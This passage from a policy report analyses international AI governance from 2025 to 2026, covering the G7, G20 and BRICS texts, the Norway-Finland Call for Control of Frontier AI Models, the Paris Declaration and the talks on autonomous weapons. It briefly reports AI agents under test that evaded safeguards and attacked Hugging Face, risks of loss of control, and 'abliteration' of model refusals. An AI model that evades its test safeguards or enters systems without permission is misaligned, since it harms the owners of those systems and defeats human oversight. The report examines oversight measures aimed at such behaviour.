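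The Global Partnership on AI gave outsiders a larger role. Canada and France promoted it as a place for experts to carry out practical projects, and 15 founding members, including India, Mexico and Singapore, launched it in 2020. At a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, its members merged it with the OECD's AI work. The combined partnership keeps the old name and began with 44 countries, including all OECD members. India, Senegal and Serbia, which are not in the OECD, have equal standing in it with the United States and Germany. But the partnership mainly produces analysis and tools, while formal recommendations are still adopted by the OECD's Council, where only OECD members decide.

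### The Hiroshima Process

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023, when governments were trying to respond to ChatGPT faster than legislation allowed. That October, the G7 published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's 11 points include testing models for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what they can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting models from theft and labelling AI-generated content where possible. Developers should also respect personal data and intellectual property. The code is mainly about safety, though one point is that developers should prioritise problems such as climate change, health and education.

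The G7 had no means of knowing whether companies followed the code, so the OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025. A company fills in a standard questionnaire about its practices and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large Japanese firms. The scheme makes companies' practices easier to compare, and a false answer could embarrass the company that gave it. However, the OECD does not check the answers, and reporting is voluntary.

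States outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, including India, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Members support the principles and share experience in applying them, but none of these four states helped write the code. Kenya has no frontier developer to regulate, so the practical benefit for it is information about the companies whose models its citizens use.

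| Club or scheme | How outsiders take part | Examples | Their share in drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | Adhere to the text | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru, Singapore | Some sit in committees; members adopt |
| Global Partnership on AI | Join as equal members | India, Senegal, Serbia | Equal within the partnership |
| Hiroshima Process | Join the Friends Group | India, Kenya, Singapore, UAE | None in the code of 2023 |
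| G7 summit | Accept the host's invitation | Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in 2026 | Join discussions; members adopt |
| G20 | Accept the host's invitation, or become a member | African Union, a member since 2023 | Members negotiate by consensus |
| BRICS | Become a partner or a member by invitation | Partners include Malaysia, Nigeria and Vietnam | Members negotiate by consensus |

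The Hiroshima Process has been losing prominence within the G7. Officials working for G7 ministers updated its reporting scheme in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the process in the texts they issued a month later, according to Tanner and colleagues.

### Évian, June 2026

France hosted the G7 at Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June 2026 and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the French company Mistral AI to join the leaders for a working lunch on regulation, networks and infrastructure. The invitation had one precedent, although Tanner and colleagues call it unprecedented. Kirton (2026) points out in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that leaders met internet executives in a formal session at Deauville in 2011, also under a French presidency.

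President Emmanuel Macron urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum" in which countries would set limits, and said that safety should not be left to technology companies, Newsday (2026) reported. The leaders' joint statement was more cautious. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), they promised closer coordination and told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The statement placed no duty on the companies whose heads had joined the leaders for lunch.

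The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Europeans came to Évian worried about American dominance of the industry, and *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (DPA, 2026) describes access as one of the summit's key topics. The demand for access to AI, usually associated with the Global South, came at Évian from some of the richest countries in the world, because most of the G7 also depends on models that Washington can withhold. A scheme based on trust would favour allies, and the reports do not indicate whether Kenya or Brazil could qualify.

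Both countries were guests in Évian, along with India, South Korea and Egypt, and France involved them throughout the discussions. The G7 adopted nine declarations, including one on children's online safety. In it, the members call for chatbots that adapt to a child's age and for joint action against AI-generated abuse material, and they aim for compatible rules among advanced economies. Of the five guests, only South Korea is normally counted as an advanced economy, though children in Cairo and Nairobi use the same chatbots.

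Digital matters made up a smaller share of the G7's promises at Évian than at Kananaskis, Canada, the year before, when they reached 47 per cent. The G7 Research Group (2026), based at the University of Toronto, argues that the substance of the Évian summit made up for this. The executives' attendance supports that view more than the joint statement does, because an assessment by officials may not lead to a common rule.

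### The G20 from Johannesburg to Miami

The G20 has a better claim to represent the countries that matter in AI. The United States and China are both members, as are Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, and the African Union has had a full seat since 2023. But the host controls the agenda and the presidency changes every year, so the agenda can change a lot from one year to the next, as it did between 2025 and 2026.

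South Africa, the first African country to hold the G20 presidency, set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. The task force treated AI as a development issue and produced two main results for Africa, neither with a binding funding commitment. The AI for Africa Initiative is a voluntary platform for G20 members and the African Union to cooperate on computing capacity, skills, data and infrastructure. The Technology Policy Assistance Facility, run by UNESCO, advises governments that are writing AI policies.

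The United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. President Donald Trump accused South Africa of persecuting its white Afrikaner minority, which the South African government denies. American diplomats also argued that, without American agreement, the summit could produce only a chair's statement, not a G20 declaration. The leaders present adopted a declaration anyway on the first day, though Argentina did not endorse it. African governments got their AI initiative into the leaders' text, but without the support of the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

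The United States then took over the presidency and reduced the agenda to cutting regulation, securing energy and promoting new technologies. Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited. South Africa is the only African member state, so its exclusion leaves the African Union with Africa's only seat. The episode also exposed a weakness in the G20's informality, since no treaty guarantees members a place and other governments did not make their own attendance depend on South Africa's.

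Igor Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (*South China Morning Post*, July 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump to meet Xi Jinping. CBS News reported that G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's resort in Doral, so there is no declaration yet. In *Finale in Miami*, the German researcher Brozus (2026) already describes the US presidency of the G20 as "disruptive".

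AI has remained on the G20 programme. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of essays published for the occasion, lists "super intelligence" and digital innovation that benefits everyone under its technology heading. The role expected of governments has changed. South Africa asked how the G20 could help a continent with little computing power, while the American themes suggest that governments help most by regulating less. In defence of the American approach, investment in data centres has probably done more to spread AI in the Gulf states and India than any G20 initiative. This is harder to argue for Ethiopia or Malawi, where few companies want to build data centres.

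The United Kingdom will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. After a meeting that Macron organised in Paris in November 2026, the UK wants to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes China and India, unlike the network of testing institutes that Britain coordinates.

Britain can put standards on the agenda and invite South Africa back, but it cannot outvote other members. Because the United States and China resist outside controls, members are more likely to agree on how to measure a model's abilities or describe an incident than on limits to what companies may build. The American and Chinese governments already discuss incidents with each other. Developing countries would also have reason to ask for something in return, such as test facilities or training, before agreeing to standards their own companies would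 have to meet.

### The Rio statement

BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance, drafted without any G7 country, at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The group then had ten members, or 11 counting Saudi Arabia, which has been invited to join but has been ambiguous about accepting. MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025) uses the higher figure. BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the summit's main text, welcomed ten partner countries, a new category for states that attend meetings without full membership.

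In the Rio statement, BRICS calls for a global system with the United Nations "at its core". This position favours the forum in which developing countries have most of the votes, and it supported the UN's panel and Dialogue a few weeks before the General Assembly set their terms. Still, six BRICS members have also founded WAICO outside the UN.

The BRICS statement opens with sovereignty, requiring global governance to "operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter". It also supports every country's right to do its own AI research and to "foster technological autonomy", as quoted by ITWeb Africa. Brazil can use this language to defend laws that bind American platforms, and China and Russia can use it to defend censorship and refuse outside inspection. The clause is easy for all of them to accept because it requires no changes at home, but this also makes it a weak basis for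 dealing with risks that cross borders.

BRICS leaders favoured open-source AI and the global sharing of technology and knowledge, Brazil's public news agency reported (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). The wording suits China, whose companies release many of the best open models, but it does not oblige them to keep doing so.

The passage on data calls for international cooperation on rules that give developing countries secure and fair access to data, but it also requires respect for privacy, intellectual property and national law. Several BRICS members restrict data exports, Russia and China strictly, so the requirement to respect national law could block much of the promised access. An Ethiopian developer who needs medical images from abroad would still depend on the law of the country that holds them.

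The BRICS text was most pointed on intellectual property. A draft seen by Reuters called for protection against unauthorised use by AI, limits on excessive data collection and ways to pay fairly for content (*BRICS leaders to call for data protections against unauthorized AI use*, 2025). Large technology companies, most of them from rich countries, have resisted paying copyright fees for training material. ITWeb Africa describes the published text as seeking to balance owners' rights with other interests. BRICS wants developing countries to be paid when others use their culture and data, which conflicts with its aim of getting them other people's technology more cheaply.

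Technical standards get less attention, but they have large consequences for trade. TechAfrica News' *A Seat at the Table* (2025) reports that the leaders wanted "inclusive, transparent, and consensus-based processes" for international norms and warned that standards must not become barriers for smaller economies. Costa Rica's minister made a similar complaint at the UN Dialogue a year later. If European buyers demand a certificate that only a few laboratories can issue, a Kenyan software firm may lose the sale even when its product is safe.

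Brazil chaired the group and clearly influenced the result. "Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few," President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the summit, and he warned against its use as a tool of manipulation by millionaires, according to D'Auria, in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. The demand for fair payment resembles a bill passed by the Brazilian Senate in December 2024, which would make AI developers pay for protected works used in training. Lula's government has also planned large public investments in AI, including a supercomputer. Brazil therefore supports the development agenda but also wants to regulate powerful companies, unlike governments that put access first and are willing to delay regulation.

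### India's turn, and where BRICS members disagree

At a meeting in September 2025, when India was about to take the chair, the BRICS foreign ministers reaffirmed that they would carry out the Rio statement (BRICS, 2025). But when they met in New Delhi in May 2026, they could not agree on a joint statement because they were divided over the war in Iran, a BRICS member. India issued a chair's statement and outcome document instead. *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) reproduces the text.

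A dispute over a war weakened the document, but nobody seems to have opposed its technology section. The AI passages welcomed India's February AI summit and, NDTV (2026) reported, committed members to carrying out the Rio statement. They also called for international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026).

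The most practical step of India's year came in Bengaluru in July, when BRICS members signed an agreement to cooperate on standards. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) calls it the group's first joint step toward setting international AI standards. If the ten countries agree on positions in advance, they could have real influence in the technical bodies where engineers negotiate these standards. Agreement may be difficult, because Indian companies that sell software to American and European clients have little reason to prefer standards built around Chinese products.

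In September the leaders, unlike their ministers, adopted a joint declaration. Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports that it recognises AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. *BRICS Summit 2026* (Dash, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned at the summit of the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals". That phrase fits American chip controls as well as the rare earth restrictions imposed by China, whose president, Xi Jinping, was present.

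Other Indian meetings also addressed access to AI. The BRICS Science Academies (2026) wrote in a joint statement that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". In October, members of parliament backed fair access for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). The repetition shows that the demand has wide support within BRICS, but it also reflects how little the members must give up to agree on it.

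The main disagreements among BRICS members appear when they choose partners. India has joined Pax Silica but apparently not WAICO. The United Arab Emirates has built its AI plans around American chips, which Russia and Iran cannot legally buy. Members also differ on domestic rules. China requires companies to register public chatbots and control their output, India has preferred voluntary guidance, and Brazil has been debating a broad law closer to the European one. The term "digital sovereignty" is broad enough to cover all three approaches without resolving their differences.

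Another dispute is whether widening access to AI should come before regulating it. Jiang Qingquan, a Chinese BRICS scholar, praised the Rio statement in *China Daily* for making the world ask how all countries can use AI "before discussing its regulation". But Brazil's own bill would regulate AI without settling that question first, and the Rio statement's clauses on data and payment are also regulation.

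China is the BRICS member best able to supply what the others ask for, and some cooperation has begun. Xi announced the China-BRICS AI centre in 2024. According to one of its experts, the centre has held 55 events to match companies with customers and trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries. That is fewer than two officials per country. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and will then host both BRICS and WAICO. This gives it a chance to expand what it offers, and gives the other members a reason to ask who sets the terms.

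### One demand in three texts

In 2025, the G7, BRICS and the G20 all adopted texts that deal with access to AI and the resources behind it. The G7 adopted a leaders' statement on AI for prosperity at Kananaskis in June. BRICS adopted its text in Rio in July, and the G20 followed in Johannesburg in November.

| Question | G7, Kananaskis | G20, Johannesburg | BRICS, Rio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for whom? | Small and medium-sized firms, mainly at home | African countries | All countries, whatever their level of development |
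| Access to what? | Compute and digital infrastructure | Compute, skills, data and infrastructure | AI technologies, with open models and data |
| On what grounds? | Productivity and growth | Development | Fairness and a right to develop |
| Who should provide it? | Member governments, through support programmes | Volunteers from the G20 and beyond | Not specified |

At the Kananaskis summit, the G7 included access to compute in a plan to get smaller businesses in its member countries to use AI. The commitment was narrow, but responsibility for it was clear because the governments that signed could pay for the programmes from their own budgets. Elsewhere in the statement, the G7 mentioned developing countries as partners with whom it would work to close digital divides.

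The G20 initiative agreed in Johannesburg shifted the intended benefits to Africa. South Africa, as chair, and the African Union, as a member, negotiated the text, which names what African countries lack. Reaching agreement required making support voluntary, so countries such as Germany or Japan could back the initiative without having to provide any chips.

The Rio document treats access to AI as something close to a right, which every country must be able to obtain and benefit from regardless of its wealth. This wording is the strongest of the three but the hardest to use, because a Zambian minister who wanted to invoke it would not know whether to write to the Chinese government, the US government or a company in California. China could have turned the principle into a commitment by offering its partners a fixed amount of computing time in the same document.

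India's BRICS document of May 2026 refers to cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, which is milder than the "must" in the Rio text. A month later at Évian, the G7 was discussing access to finished American models for countries that the United States trusts. Such access would be worth more to a government than any of the 2025 texts, but the United States could withdraw it.

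## The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Declaration

Norway and Finland belong to the OECD but not to the G7, the G20 or BRICS, so they rarely set the agenda among the largest economies. On 21 September 2026, as leaders arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly, the two countries launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Seven weeks later, a meeting in Paris under President Emmanuel Macron produced a declaration on AI safety and security, signed by both governments and companies. Both texts return to the severe risks that the New Delhi summit declaration left out. More governments back the Call, and its proposal for the UN is bolder, but the Paris Declaration makes more detailed promises.

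### What prompted the Call

Warnings from inside the AI industry persuaded the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, to contact other governments. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), which published the interview five days before the launch, names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among the executives who had raised concerns. The week before, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Over 1,000 AI workers in the United States had also signed an appeal to slow down.

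Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that no experiment can check. But the leaders who signed the Call also cited recent events, writing that capable AI systems had been getting around test safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and entering real systems without permission. They named no company, but the description fits the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, gave a more general reason in the announcement of the appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). He said countries could compete over AI, cooperate on it or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. Støre added that AI was very useful for the economy, science and public services, but that the most advanced models should develop no faster than people could control them. The Call doesn't ask for a pause.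 Neither Norway nor Finland has a frontier developer, so the controls would have little effect on their own companies.

### Three requests

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is about a page long and addresses companies, governments and UN members in turn.

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and want independent evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. It is unclear what would make the testing mandatory, because the text does not ask governments to pass a law, and a company could later drop a rule it had set for itself. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the appeal as one for "binding safety measures", which goes further than the Call's wording. Testing before release also would not have prevented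 the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. To prevent a repeat, companies would need more secure test environments, which the Call does not mention.

Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". This access is the main benefit for developing countries, and it is narrower than what they usually request. A Kenyan regulator could find out whether a model is safe in Kiswahili, for example, but would not get any chips or data centres. The leaders added that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Governments had reason to worry about this after Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, since a safety rule can also be a reason to withhold a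 model.

The most ambitious request is for UN members to explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, make it possible to verify that developers follow them, and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. Such a threshold is a level of ability that governments consider dangerous enough to need a joint response. One example would be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

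The leaders did not explain how the process would work, but it would need at least four steps. Governments would agree on the thresholds and on tests that show when a model has reached one. Developers or outside evaluators would run those tests on new models. Someone would report a result above the threshold to the institution, which would call a meeting. Finally, the states at the meeting would decide whether to act.

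An advantage of this design is that governments would only have to agree beforehand on when to talk, not on what to prohibit. That should be easier to accept for a state that dislikes the idea of a global regulator. The disadvantage is that no action follows automatically. The Call leaves open who would choose the thresholds, who could inspect a model, and whether the system would cover models that companies use only internally. Speed is also a problem. OpenAI's agents carried out their attack within five days, and an international meeting can easily take longer to arrange.

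The Call revives the idea of shared thresholds from the 2024 Seoul summit and moves it to the UN, where every state could take part. Stubb, who signed the Call, went further in the Finnish announcement. He encouraged UN members to take steps towards having such institutions, whereas the Call asks them only to "explore" creating one. The Call's weaker wording was probably easier for 20 governments to accept.

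Some campaigners wanted governments to act faster on their own. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the week's calls for coordination on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked every country to introduce four measures immediately:

- licences that companies must obtain before developing a system and again before releasing it;
- liability for companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
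- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors;
- exclusion from the national market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Governments could adopt most of these through national laws, without waiting for a new institution. But a small country that excluded a leading company would lose access to its models, and it could not halt research in California or China. The Call is weaker on enforcement but takes account of this second problem, because its proposed institution would bring together the states where the developers are based, if they agreed to join.

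### The first signatories

The Call began with 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, and presidents or heads of government signed for the rest.

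Among the countries on the list from outside Europe, Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the Emirates belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and South Africa and the Emirates are also in BRICS. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, supported exploring another institution through the UN two months after his country co-founded WAICO. The two positions are compatible for a government that wants both training from China and a say in the control of frontier models.

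South Africa and Türkiye signed the Call although neither had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about access to AI. Their reasons may have had little to do with the content of either text. Still, the two signatures, along with Kenya's, are further evidence that governments outside the rich world will support safety measures if asked.

The Call had much less support in other regions. The first list includes no country from Latin America or South Asia, and none of the world's poorest. Brazil, India and Indonesia, which usually strongly influence the positions of developing countries, are missing. Sweden and Lithuania did not join their Nordic and Baltic neighbours at the launch, and only eight of the EU's 27 members signed. Von der Leyen's signature committed the Commission politically but not the other 19 governments.

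The total has since grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September. Aguirre's figure of 22 countries seems to be the number of leaders. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). About ten governments had joined in six weeks, but most UN members had still not signed.

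The United States and China were not among the first signatories. In his speech to the General Assembly the day after the launch, President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Stanciuc noted that the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by then either. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* covered France's absence, which was surprising because France chaired the Security Council's meeting on AI safety that same week. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to broker a separate global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. Competition over who leads may explain the French and British absences better than disagreement over the content, since both governments soon signed a declaration that cites the Call with approval.

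### The Paris meeting

On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. It was the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the United States did not sign the resulting text. Stubb joined by video, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

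France published the declaration as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and Canada published it as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), dated 10 November, has the fullest list of signatories. The text refers to areas of consensus in "today's discussions", but France and Canada had it online that same evening, so officials and companies had presumably settled most of the wording before the meeting, as governments do before the AI summits.

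### What states and developers promised

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, focused on misuse, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on systems that escape human control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. They see a role for the international evaluation network in making this material accessible to countries in different regions. Free test methods would help a small institute in a poor country, but it would still need staff and computing power to use them.

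Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment goes beyond the Call, which mentions only testing before release. It is relevant to the Hugging Face attack because those agents were still being tested. Companies should also monitor new abilities in real time and protect employees who report problems internally.

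The shutdown promise applies only to operations within a company's control. This excludes most copies of open models, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. The developers acknowledge the related danger of people removing safeguards from models, for example through "abliteration", which means editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. But they also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety, and the declaration does not restrict the release of open models.

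Governments make fewer firm promises. The clearest is to provide secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, so employees can report serious risks without fear of being fired or prosecuted. Governments only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. This matters to countries that use foreign models. If an American system caused an accident in Sierra Leone, victims might need to sue in the United States, which has not signed the declaration.

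All the signatories also commit to sharing information and giving early warning. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and of quickly reporting serious cyber attacks, losses of control and early signs of harm. They have not agreed to set up a common reporting body, but they will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help and what it might cover.

### Nine states and nine companies

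On the official Dutch list, the nine states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's report of 10 November gives six countries and ten companies. It leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and includes the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is not on the official list.

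Five of the nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had signed the Call at its launch. Three more G7 members, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, support the Paris text. Germany had signed the Call but is not on the Paris list. The European Commission is not on it either, even though the EU has the most extensive AI law of any signatory of either text. At least five of the seven G7 members support one or both texts.

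The Paris Declaration attracted fewer developing countries than the Call. Sierra Leone is the only African signatory and by far the poorest. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, which had given the Call much of its geographical breadth, did not sign. The meeting had about 50 participants, many of them from companies and research groups, so it could include only a small share of the world's governments. It is unclear which of the absent states France had invited.

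OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important signatories because both develop frontier models. Google and Meta did not sign, and no Chinese company did. Musk's AI company did not sign either, although he was one of the executives whose warnings had alarmed Støre. Several of the other signatories are smaller or make specialised products. Synthesia, for example, produces AI-generated video presenters, and its ability to shut down a model matters less to public safety than OpenAI's.

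### How firm the two texts are

Neither text is a treaty, and no court could enforce either as one. The Paris Declaration is firmer in one respect, because the companies that signed it made promises about their own conduct. No company signed the Call, in which political leaders mostly ask others to act.

| Point | The Call, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; about 30 countries by November | Nine states and nine companies |
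| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Common framework; outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Common classification and timely sharing, including of early signs of harm |
| Shutdown | Absent | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms, including during training |
| Thresholds | States meet when AI crosses one | Absent |
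| New institution | UN members explore creating one | Absent; signatories explore a mechanism for sharing information |
| Liability | Absent | Governments recognise a need for clear laws |
| Help for poorer countries | Access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | More accessible test results and a public repository |

The wording on testing weakened once companies were among the signatories. The Call includes mandatory testing and independent evaluators with sufficient access. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outside experts test its models for a few days before release could keep this promise without changing anything.

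Another passage, which could have more effect, commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. The companies have thus publicly accepted any demanding standards that the authorities have adopted. The promise adds nothing in countries without such standards, and a government that prefers light regulation can decline to adopt any.

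The Paris text also falls short of what companies promised in Seoul. There, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, said they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. The Paris signatories praise the Seoul commitments without repeating that pledge. They promise to be able to shut a model down but do not say when they would have to.

The November declaration omits the institution proposed in September. France, Britain and Japan may not have wanted one, or the companies may have preferred to deal with national authorities. The organisers may also have thought that a proposal for the UN did not belong in a declaration with companies. The five states that signed both texts support the institution in the first but did not get it into the second.

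### Criticism and what followed

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. The text provides for no inspectors, penalties or deadlines, and it does not require signatories to report on their progress. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed to disclose a known danger, the declaration would give governments no new power to respond.

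In his message on the day of the meeting, Macron defended the result as a shared commitment to act, saying that everyone had made commitments on independent public evaluation of risks, alerts after serious incidents and the responsibility of developers. This summarizes the contents fairly but does not address enforcement. The better argument for the declaration is that some of its promises are specific enough for outsiders to check. It will be obvious whether the signatories create the repository and publish evaluations in a standard format, and employees can expose a company that has no working shutdown mechanism.

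Most of the follow-up so far has come from Norway. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported that in October the government was working on a new AI safety strategy while researchers warned of AI-driven cyber attacks and biological threats. At the start of November, Norway urged the EU to focus on concrete results in AI. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026). The government could use the chairmanship to keep working with its neighbours on standards and testing, although none of them has a leading AI company to regulate.

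The agreement with Britain may prove more useful. On 12 November the two countries' ministers for AI and digital affairs signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Oslo. They plan to share good practice on testing between Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, and to look for ways their international initiatives can reinforce each other. Britain's institute has far more experience of testing frontier models, and Norway also gains a partner inside the G20. The statement creates no legal obligations, and cooperation depends on available resources.

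By early December there was no public sign that the signatories of the Call had drafted a mandate for the proposed institution, chosen its first thresholds or put the idea to the General Assembly. The second UN Dialogue in May 2027 would be an obvious place to raise the proposal, because governments will be looking for common understandings there. But the Dialogue covers only non-military AI, so governments could not use it to discuss military systems that might cross a dangerous threshold. Norway and Britain are themselves looking for opportunities to develop and test military AI together under their November statement.

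## Autonomous weapons and military AI

The UN Dialogue covers only non-military AI, so governments negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. Several armed forces already have such weapons. In most AI forums, developing countries ask for access while richer states discuss limits, but many developing and non-aligned states have asked for stricter rules on autonomous weapons than the major military powers will accept.

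### Expert talks under a consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003. At least 65 UN members have not joined the CCW, so they have no formal say in its decisions.

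In December 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) created a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons (Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, *Final report*, 2017). Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance of campaign groups, wanted the 2021 review conference to give the group a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the states could not agree on that mandate. Since 2023 the group's task has been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus and without prejudging the instrument's nature (Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, 2025). The experts can therefore draft most of the content of a treaty without agreeing that the text will become one.

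Consensus gives every party a veto over procedure as well as substance. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual CCW meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, so delegates met informally, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). The 2025 meeting, chaired by a Ugandan diplomat, used a shortened format and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

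The experts nevertheless produced a detailed draft. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human user. Any part of the draft could still change, because the experts had agreed that no part was final until the whole text was final.

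The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The ban would cover a swarm of drones whose users could not limit its attacks to military targets. The draft would allow other autonomous weapons under conditions such as enough human judgement and control, and limits on their targets, area and period of operation. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles could meet these conditions.

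Existing law already forbids much of what the first part would prohibit, so a treaty's effect would depend largely on the second part and on how broadly states define the weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a broader ban that includes all autonomous weapons designed to attack people. In the 2025 talks, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition only to reach consensus could damage the discussions for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that the experts needed both quality and consensus, and could achieve them.

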